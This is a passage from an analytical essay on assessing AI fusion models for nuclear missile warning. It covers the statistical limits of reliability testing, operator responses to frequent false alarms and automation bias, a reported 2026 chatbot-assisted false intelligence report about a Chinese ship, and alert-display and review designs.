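Suppose assessors have confidence c, based on the design, that a system raises no more than one false alarm in 1,000 years. They want to know whether it raises no more than one in 100. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in 1,000 years if they are right and just over one in 100 if they are wrong. After T quiet years, their confidence that the system meets the one-in-100 standard is

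c × e^(−T/1000) ÷ [c × e^(−T/1000) + (1 − c) × e^(−T/100)]

| Confidence from the design | Confidence after 10 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 327 |
| 80% | 81% | 173 |
| 90% | 91% | 83 |

Good design evidence can therefore cut the testing needed from 300 years to 83. But ten years of testing adds only one or two percentage points of confidence, so nearly all of the confidence still comes from the design. The method usefully shows this dependence, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

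Engineers can also test the hazards they know about. Suppose the Sun and a satellite line up in a way that could cause a false alarm once every ten years. If engineers simulate 60 varied alignments and the model raises no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent per alignment, or at most one false alarm from this cause every 200 years on average. Observing 60 real alignments would take 600 years.

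This reply is the most promising, but it depends on knowing how often each hazard occurs. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use, and cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

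Hazard tests also miss any hazard that is not on the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing, which limits the risk of stopping while new kinds of failure are still too likely to appear. The guarantee covers only inputs like those the testers sample. If their simulator never produces sunlight glinting off high clouds, no stopping rule can reveal that omission.

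Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and noted that cheap computing had made far more simulated testing possible. They thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether testers can recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

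### What retraining does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the surest way to rule this out is to run the repaired version for a long time. A conventional fix changes a few identifiable lines of code, but retraining a neural network can change every weight in it, including those behind answers that were already right.

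If engineers retrain a model every year, no version can have more than one year without false alarms, and the upper bound on the current version's rate never falls below three false alarms a year. Past results can also stop applying even if the model stays the same. Zhao argues that anyone who claims a model is reliable should state which version and conditions of use the claim covers, and which changes would require a new assessment. For a fusion model, those changes would surely include a new satellite or a different alarm threshold.

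Discarding the whole record would waste useful evidence, though. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) presents a way to combine an old system's history with confidence that its replacement is better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it has fewer hazardous situations. Under the example's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

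The value of the old evidence also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence that the car is safe enough from 84 to 90 percent. More winter driving would add little, because it can't show whether the car does worse in summer. This example changes the driving conditions but keeps the software fixed. Old tests might count for much less after a model is retrained, because the effects of retraining are harder to predict than those of a change in weather.

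To justify carrying evidence over, engineers could run both versions on the same archived data. If the new model raises no extra alarms in 20 years of data, the upper bound on its extra false alarms is about one every seven years. This check is valuable but falls far short of showing that the new model is no worse at the level of one false alarm a century. Engineers would have a stronger case if they retrained only one sensor's part of the model and left the rest, including the alarm threshold, unchanged. The shared layers could still respond differently to the altered features.

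### Testing the hit rate

A model that never sounds an alarm will raise no false alarms in any number of quiet years, so the hit rate needs its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record an alarm system's failures without distinguishing missed events from false alarms. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to use it cautiously.

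With no real attacks, evidence about the hit rate comes from three main sources, which exercise different parts of the chain.

| Source | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A country's own test launches | Sensors and fusion, on real missiles launched at known times | Large attacks, enemy missiles, attempts to blind sensors |
| Foreign launches | Sensors and fusion on another country's missiles, and sometimes the officers' assessment | Large attacks, and usually flight paths towards the country being warned |
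| Simulated attacks | Fusion, displays and conferences, for attacks of any size | The sensors, and anything the simulator's designers did not imagine |

The Soviet training launches of March 1980 tested more of the warning chain than most launches do, because they led to a threat assessment conference. Ordinary launches provide much more data. If a system detected all of 600 launches in a year, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 0.5 percent for launches of that kind. But many launches involve the same few missiles and sites, so 600 launches provide less evidence than 600 independent tests. A launch that every sensor missed might also never be counted. A country can avoid that problem with its own test launches, because it knows when they happened.

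An attack warning requires the sensors, the fusion model and the officers all to work. Suppose that 600 launches test the sensors, 100 simulated attacks test the fusion model and 20 exercises test the officers, all without a miss. The lower bounds on their hit rates are then 99.5, 97 and 86 percent. Multiplying these bounds gives only 83 percent for all three together, and that figure assumes that the simulations and exercises resemble a real attack.

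### Replay, silent running and test signals

Before a new model takes over, engineers can test it with archived data, live data or artificial signals. *Replay* means feeding it recorded sensor readings to find out whether it would have raised false alarms. Replay is fast and repeatable, so it is the best way to compare two versions. It also works better for missile warning than for driving. Salako and Muhammad note that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, the braking changes what happens next, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A missile alarm doesn't change what was in the sky, although officers might respond by pointing a sensor somewhere else.

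Butler and Finelli showed that fast testing can save an enormous amount of time if a system normally receives inputs slowly. But replaying 20 years of data in a week still tests the system on only 20 years of observations. Even if a model raised no false alarms on a complete archive dating back to the first warning satellites of the early 1970s, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would still be about one in 18 years, and the sensors have changed since then. The archive must also contain raw readings, because the old software may have discarded data that the new model would mistake for a missile. If engineers trained the model on the archive, a lack of false alarms during replay is very weak evidence that they will be rare in use.

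*Silent running* means connecting the new model to the live feeds while the old system stays in charge and nobody acts on the new model's output. This shows how the model handles current sensors, late messages and missing data. Each year of silent running provides only a year of evidence, but engineers don't have to wait for a serious false alarm to learn from it. They can investigate every disagreement between the two systems and measure a reduction in common, low-level false alarms within weeks or months. That reduction doesn't guarantee fewer serious false alarms, which may have different causes. Silent running also can't show how officers would respond to the alerts, since they never receive them.

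Injecting test signals shows whether a known signal reaches the people who need it, not how often false alarms occur. The test covers only what comes after the point of injection. An artificial plume added to the satellite data tests the fusion model and the displays, while a message added after fusion tests only the links and screens, and neither tests the satellite. Injection can also cause a false alarm, as exercise data did in November 1979. Testing at a separate facility, like the one NORAD built afterwards, avoids that risk but can't show that the live connections work.

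## How operators respond to alarms that are almost always false

Silent running can show how a fusion model behaves, but not how officers will respond to its alerts. Officers are part of the warning system, with their own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and years of false alarms can change both. They can ignore a real alert or act on a false one, and researchers have found many examples of both mistakes.

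### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The engineering researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two habits people develop with alarms. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means getting on with other things while it is silent. For example, people comply with a smoke alarm when they leave the house because it sounds, and rely on it when they go to bed without checking the kitchen because it is silent.

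In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alarm less credible, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring. An operator who relies less on the alarm should spend more time checking the raw data. A perfectly logical operator would keep the two effects separate. If a smoke alarm has never missed a fire, its silence is still good evidence that there is no fire, even if burnt toast often sets it off.

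Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 scored trials, the gauge went out of its safe range, and the students had to report it. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was either perfect or right in 60 percent of trials. The last column of the table below shows how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, measured as d′.

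| Aid | Failures the aid caught | Aid's false alarms | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |

Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid still responded to all its alarms, but they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95 percent of the failures it missed.

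False alarms affected both how students responded to alerts and how they behaved during silences. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid often rejected its alerts. They also controlled the ball badly before any alert had sounded, with a tracking error at least 1.8 times that of students with the perfect aid. They were apparently checking the gauge during silences, although the aid had never missed a failure and they had been told that its errors were false alarms. This is probably because false alarms are conspicuous and make people doubt the whole device.

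A lower alarm threshold can be worth having even if it causes more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a steering task while watching a display of nearby aircraft, with an alert that warned of possible collisions. When the alert had a lower threshold and gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

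The two results are compatible. In the pilots' experiments, lowering the threshold was worthwhile because it cut the share of missed conflicts from 22 to 9 percent and reduced the alert's credibility only from 78 to 72 percent. In the students' experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid had a credibility of only 56 percent. Missile warning is far outside the range of either experiment, since a threat assessment conference is real perhaps 1 time in 2,000.

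### The cry-wolf effect

The loss of response after repeated false alarms is called the *cry-wolf effect*. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. A single cancelled threat could therefore reduce fear of the next one, though someone who feels less fear may still act on the warning.

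Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often students responded to alarms while working on a demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about half of the alarms when half were true. Most of the others answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it is a poor strategy. If 75 percent of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. A person who answers a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time. When real events are very rare, matching misses nearly all of them. An officer who answered 1 in 2,000 alarms at random, because 1 in 2,000 is real, would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of answering the real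 one.

Formal procedures partly guard against complacency about false alarms. In 1979, officers kept joining conferences on possible threats, although any of them could have guessed that each alarm was false. But procedures can't make officers take the calls seriously, and Marshal Shulman's complaint about complacency that year suggests that some people didn't.

People perform worse with a sufficiently unreliable aid than with none. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled about 20 earlier studies and put the break-even point at roughly 70 percent reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) puts it at 70 to 75 percent. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a bad aid even when they would do better alone, although they could avoid the harm by ignoring it.

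The 70 percent figure doesn't apply to missile warning because "reliability" in these studies usually means accuracy, which is a poor measure of a system's alarms when events are very rare.

False alarms don't always reduce compliance in experiments. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

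### Why people miss rare targets

People who search for something themselves also miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it can also affect trained radiologists and airport security officers.

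The best field evidence comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers. In a later session where half of the scans showed cancer, radiologists missed 12 percent of the same cancers.

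*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one (a higher threshold, in signal detection theory), with no reliable change in their ability to distinguish targets from background (d′). The true increase in reluctance may be smaller than the published average, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

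Raising the threshold is partly sensible. An ideal searcher with a d′ of 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should miss 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contain one, and 51 percent when only 1 percent do. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent, so they moved their thresholds less than this searcher would. But missing a bomb or a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, so a threshold that gives the most correct answers may be far too high.

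Feedback seems to make the shift larger, since Caruso and colleagues found a bigger effect in experiments where searchers learned after every trial whether they were right. Missile-warning officers get feedback of this kind, because within about half an hour of any alarm they know whether a missile has landed, and so far none has. However, few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, and no experiment can measure how often people miss a target that never appears.

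The effect also matters when a learned model filters the data first. Northrop Grumman's filter for infrared satellites may flag a doubtful track and leave the decision to an operator. If nearly every flagged track is false, the operator will soon expect the next one to be false too. The operator is then least likely to recognize a real launch when the filter has misjudged it.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

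Tornado warnings provide evidence of how people respond to real alarms about real danger. About three-quarters of the warnings issued in the United States are false alarms, so people have many opportunities to lose trust in them.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. If they are right, issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes causes some deaths as well as preventing others.

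Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false share were unrelated to the actual share. People who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to report taking protective action.

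The two studies have complementary weaknesses. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which matter most, but they inferred from the deaths that people had ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their adjustments missed, such as how sturdy the houses are. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but what people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a real warning.

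The survey casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that residents keep a rough count of false alarms and respond accordingly. It doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect, since people can lose interest in warnings without being able to estimate how many were false. The evidence from deaths seems slightly more persuasive, but the question is open. Even a firm answer would be a poor guide to how duty officers behave, because their job is to respond and their alarms are far less likely to be correct than tornado warnings, which are right one time in four.

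### When people trust the machine too much

The opposite mistake is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. The standard military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three people. Messmer points out that human operators were in the loop.

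Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly was apparently not working. The battery had no communications link to its headquarters, so the crew couldn't see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry noted that crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little training in recognizing false alarms. It concluded that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

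The base rate of real threats was also low. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce some false targets.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues use the phrase "apparent over-reliance", which fits the Tornado's destruction better than "automation bias" because it doesn't make the crew who fired sound lazy. They had been taught to trust the machine, had no second source and believed that they might die if they waited, and many careful people would have fired in that position.

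In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the result is at best weak evidence about officers. But it suggests that a short introductory course on AI might make officers trust it more than they should.

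Experiments give little reason to hope that people will trust a machine appropriately if it displays its confidence or reasoning. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a good aid with a d′ of 3 gave an estimate of its certainty with each verdict. People used this advice so badly that the combined performance of person and aid came close to the worst of the models the researchers chose for comparison. Pairs of humans combined their judgments much more efficiently.

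Besides trusting an aid too little, people can trust its good and bad advice almost equally. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants used an aid designed to be transparent and followed its advice in 75 percent of the ordinary trials in which it was right and 68 percent of those in which it was wrong. The 68 percent is an improvement on the 85 percent who followed wrong advice in an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, but it is still close to the rate for correct advice.

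Participants' stated trust in the aid explained only about 20 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. A commander who asks officers whether they trust a new fusion model will therefore learn little about how they will respond to its alarms.

Chatbots raise a further problem because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and may defer to the model even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

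### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report written with a chatbot's help. CNN revealed this that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), by Lillis and Cohen, which relies on four anonymous sources.

According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the incident began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a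 standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead reports that the analyst found out that AI had generated the report. That version is probably garbled, because the analyst had used the chatbot and already knew.

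CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that nobody has identified the chatbot or said whether it was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

The report's familiar format seems to have been a large part of the problem. A commander reading it had no obvious way to tell that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A single model had also interpreted both kinds of source behind the conclusion, though the use of two might have looked like corroboration. Checking the underlying evidence exposed the error, much as the empty sensor feeds had shown that the missile warnings of June 1980 were false.

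One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been serious, but both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions before it led to war, let alone nuclear war.

The public evidence is also limited so far. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to investigate this case and a strike in Iran that reportedly relied on outdated map data. Their letter referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish either failure. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence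 agencies, but nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

The ship case involved an intelligence report, not a false satellite or radar reading, so it doesn't belong on a list of false missile alerts. It still matters for missile warning because the fusion software the Pentagon has requested would take in intelligence reports, and a false report could raise an attack score just as a true one would.

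### What a person can add to a fused verdict

Officials often offer reassurance that a human will stay in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any important step. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that this consensus overshadows a less obvious danger: AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Messmer similarly worries that operators may have too little time or information to challenge a model's mistake. Human approval is reassuring only if the person can catch the machine's mistakes, and we can estimate how reliably they do so by treating them as another sensor.

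A person's approval has a likelihood ratio, like any other reading. The table gives rough values, counting correct advice from an aid as a real alarm.

| Who checks | What they can check | How much approval improves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Officers on the 1979 conference calls | Separate sensor feeds and other command posts | About 39 times |
| Dixon's students with the false-alarm-prone aid | The gauge itself | 2.7 times |
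| Users of the transparent aid in 2025 | The aid's advice and the task in front of them | 1.1 times |
| Someone who sees only a score | Nothing else | 1 time (no improvement) |

The figure for 1979 assumes that the officers would have recognized every real attack, which nobody has tested. The tasks also differ too much for an exact comparison. But the students' results show that people can be useful even when they make many mistakes. The students accepted 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones, so 77 percent of the alarms they accepted were true, compared with 56 percent of all alarms.

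The last row follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model issues 1,000 alerts with the same score, and one of them is real. If the screen shows only the score, the officer sees the same thing 1,000 times. Approving half of the alerts at random would let through about half of the false alarms and have an even chance of letting through the real one. An approved alert would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

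An officer might know something that isn't on the screen, for example, that another command has scheduled an exercise for that morning. Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, but he needed to know how many missiles the system had detected to judge whether the alarm fit it. A score of 97 percent alone would not have let him make that comparison. Political knowledge can also help, unless the model already includes it.

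Officers can remember the base rate. If every previous alert with a score of 97 percent was false, they have good reason to discount the next one, and doing so could prevent a disaster if the model's scores are inflated. But they would discount every alert with that score equally, so this doesn't help them identify a real one. Engineers could get the same effect by correcting the scores or raising the threshold.

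The history of false missile alerts is limited evidence that human judgment works. Defenders of the system reasonably point out that people have stopped every known false alert before anyone launched a weapon, but an officer who dismissed every alert without looking would also have been right every time since 1960. We can tell from this record that people have been willing to disbelieve warnings, but not whether they would believe a correct one.

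After its false alert in 2018, Hawaii adopted a rule requiring a second person to approve alerts. The rule is a sensible precaution against one employee's mistake, but a fault in a fusion model can mislead two officers as easily as one if both see only the model's score.

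## Which design choices keep alarms informative, and what they cost

A second officer can catch a fusion model's mistake only by checking information other than the model's score. One way to guarantee that the officer has this information is to send the data from each type of sensor to the command post separately.

### A separate model for each type of sensor

In this design, one model assesses only satellite data, another assesses only radar data, and officers see both results. Officers can still use a fused picture to work out where missiles are heading, but only as advice. A high-confidence report of an attack requires both models to detect it separately. Richter and Tom would count such "dual algorithms" as a sign that China requires dual phenomenology. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) similarly recommends several algorithms trained on different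 data, and a warning system that still works if the AI fails.

The purpose is to remove the common causes of error that a shared model adds. In the earlier two-sensor example, cutting the error correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the credibility of a joint alarm from 0.9 percent to about 8 percent. Nobody has published the correlation between errors in real warning chains, so the size of the benefit is a guess. The best evidence is indirect, such as Nagao and Machida's finding that five different models rarely all failed on the same object.

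Keeping the chains separate takes deliberate effort. They need separate simulators, so that they don't share the same blind spots, and preferably separate teams and networks. Installing software updates on different days is an easy extra precaution, because a faulty update then can't change both chains' results at once.

Requiring both chains to detect an attack means that more attacks are missed. If each chain detects 95 percent of attacks and they miss independently, both detect the same attack about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). In the earlier example, a model that added the two sensors' scores caught 97 percent with the same false-alarm rate, so keeping the chains separate misses about 7 more attacks in 100. The difference is probably smaller in a large attack, where each chain has hundreds of missiles to detect. It is larger if the attacker has already destroyed the radars, because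 then the two chains can't both confirm the attack.

The delay may matter more. On Blair's schedule for a Russian attack, a president who waits for the radar assessment at minute 15 has only two minutes left to deliberate. Officers can reduce the problem by briefing the president on the satellite assessment immediately and requiring the radar assessment only before a launch order. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine, there may be no time left either way.

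Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers are hard to confirm with two types of sensor because they give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and don't follow predictable paths.

Staffing two independent teams may be harder than paying for a second set of software. Higgins puts the planned modernization of US nuclear forces at $1.7 trillion over 30 years, and the software would be a tiny part of that.

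Officers could still defer to the fused picture, even if the rules call it advice. Making them record a judgment on each chain before the fused score appears could guard against this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that measures of this kind made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice than explanations alone did. People disliked the designs that helped most, and officers with four minutes to report would probably dislike them too.

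### What the screen shows

If a score already includes the chance of attack assumed before the alert, a president may count a crisis twice. Engineers can prevent this by showing that chance separately from the likelihood ratio of the readings. The table below gives an example of such a display. The ratio for two sensors allows for a correlation of 0.1 between their false alarms.

| Assumed chance of attack before the alert | One sensor fires (ratio 950) | Both fire (ratio 9,000) |
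|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

The table shows how much of the conclusion comes from the sensors and how much from the political situation. Two advisers who disagree about the chance of an attack can use different rows without arguing about the radar.

The drawback is that somebody has to write down the chance of an attack, and any figure will be easy to criticise. Showing rows for a range of estimates is more honest than giving one number, but it gives a president more to absorb in a few minutes.

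The display also shouldn't show a larger likelihood ratio than testing can support. If a system goes through 30,000 independent event-free observations without a false alarm, the rule of three puts its false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. With a hit rate of 95 percent, that supports a ratio of 9,500. A model might calculate a ratio of ten million from the same readings, but anything above 9,500 would be extrapolation.

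*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) provides some evidence that people make better decisions when they see probabilities. Participants used overnight forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. Freezing nights were common enough for participants to learn what the probabilities meant, but missile attacks are too rare for missile officers to do the same.

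A list of the sensors that contributed to an alert would help in a different way, by letting officers check the alert against the sensors, as they did in June 1980. A model that blends its inputs early can't supply such a list. Software can estimate how much each input influenced the score, but if the model is faulty, that estimate doesn't give officers an independent observation to check it against. The screen would need to show the sensors' own data, or results from separate processing chains.

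### Graded alerts

A single alarm sounds the same whether a reading barely crosses the threshold or is far above it. *Graded alerts* have two or more levels of urgency. The earlier detector with a d′ of 4 sounded at likelihood ratios above 1,000, and about 1 in 160 of its alarms was real. Engineers could split that alarm into an amber level for ratios from 1,000 to a million and a red level for anything higher. About 1 in 180 amber alerts would then be real, compared with 75 percent of red alerts.

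The grades use information the detector already had, so they don't make it any better at finding attacks. Only about one in eight of the attacks it detects would reach red. The red level is also the most vulnerable to unexpected extreme readings, such as those from a rare reflection that looks just like a missile.

NORAD's three conferences were already a graded alert system, which made sense because a weak alarm can justify starting bomber engines but not launching missiles. But NORAD's labels, such as "high confidence", had no tested meaning. Tying each grade to a range of likelihood ratios would give it a meaning that can be tested.

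Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed but mostly favourable results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had people do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. An automated monitor used colours or spoken phrases to indicate how likely it was that the numbers contained a signal. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

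Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with on-or-off ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. People trusted the graded system more, complied with its alarms more often and did better at both of their tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data. But Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did no better with a three-level collision alert than with a two-level one.

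These results support offering graded alerts together with access to the underlying readings. They are less informative about how officers would respond to an amber alert that is false 179 times in 180. Officers might learn to ignore amber, and the system could show only amber for the first few minutes of a real attack, while evidence accumulates.

### AI that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm

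Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed using AI to argue that an alert is false. Most proposals for AI in missile warning would instead use it to detect attacks faster or more accurately. Sankaran reasoned that American warning is already fast, so AI might add only small improvements in speed. Decision-makers also fear starting a nuclear war by mistake, and an algorithm trained on past false alerts could test the current alert from several angles and give them grounds for restraint.

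Sankaran cites two officers who held back in 1983. Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellites. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising US readiness in response. A later review for the president called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Both men relied on little more than instinct, so a tool that gave such officers evidence would be valuable.

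We can treat the tool as one more sensor. Suppose it flags 80 percent of false alarms and wrongly flags 5 percent of real attacks. A flag then multiplies the odds that an alarm is false by 16. In the earlier crisis example, a flag would lower the chance that the alarm is real from 38 percent to 4 percent.

But if the tool finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 74 percent. This is dangerous if the tool shares the warning model's errors, because it would fail to flag some false alarms and officers would take the lack of a flag as confirmation of the attack. The risk is greatest if engineers build both from the same data or feed both the same processed readings.

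The other difficulty is that serious false alerts provide little training data, because few are well documented and those few have little in common. Even a known fault is hard to detect, as NORAD found when the June 1980 error returned. But satellites produce low-level false tracks in large numbers, so a learned filter has many examples to train on, as Northrop Grumman's project shows. Agahi describes a similar use, which is to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

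The tool could also classify a real attack as a false alarm. If it learned that five missiles on a satellite display usually mean sunlight on clouds, an enemy who knew this could launch five missiles when the Sun was in the right place. Frightened officers would also have a strong motive to believe any machine that reported no attack.

A more limited version of the tool would avoid some of these problems by running a fixed list of checks, such as whether an exercise is under way, whether the sensors' own data matches the display, and whether the Sun is near a satellite's line of sight. It would report "exercise data found" or "no known fault found" instead of producing an argument. Officers would know exactly what it had checked. It would miss any fault that is not on the list, but officers would be less likely to mistake a report of no known fault for proof that the alarm is real.

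### Reviews and laws

Some common causes are invisible to any one team, because the people who run the radars may not know that a contractor used the same simulator for the satellite model. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use.

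NTI argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that testing can validate the technology. It also notes that people building advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Reviewers would need both kinds of knowledge.

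Odom argued for independent reviewers in 1980, but nobody has measured how many false alarms such reviews prevent. The reviews also have practical limits. Reviewers need access to some of a country's most closely held secrets, and if engineers retrain a model every year, a two-year review will describe a version no longer in use.

American law mostly covers the later steps, when someone gives and carries out a launch order. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of that year's defence policy law, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, listing how the weapons function, how crews validate orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". It also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks.

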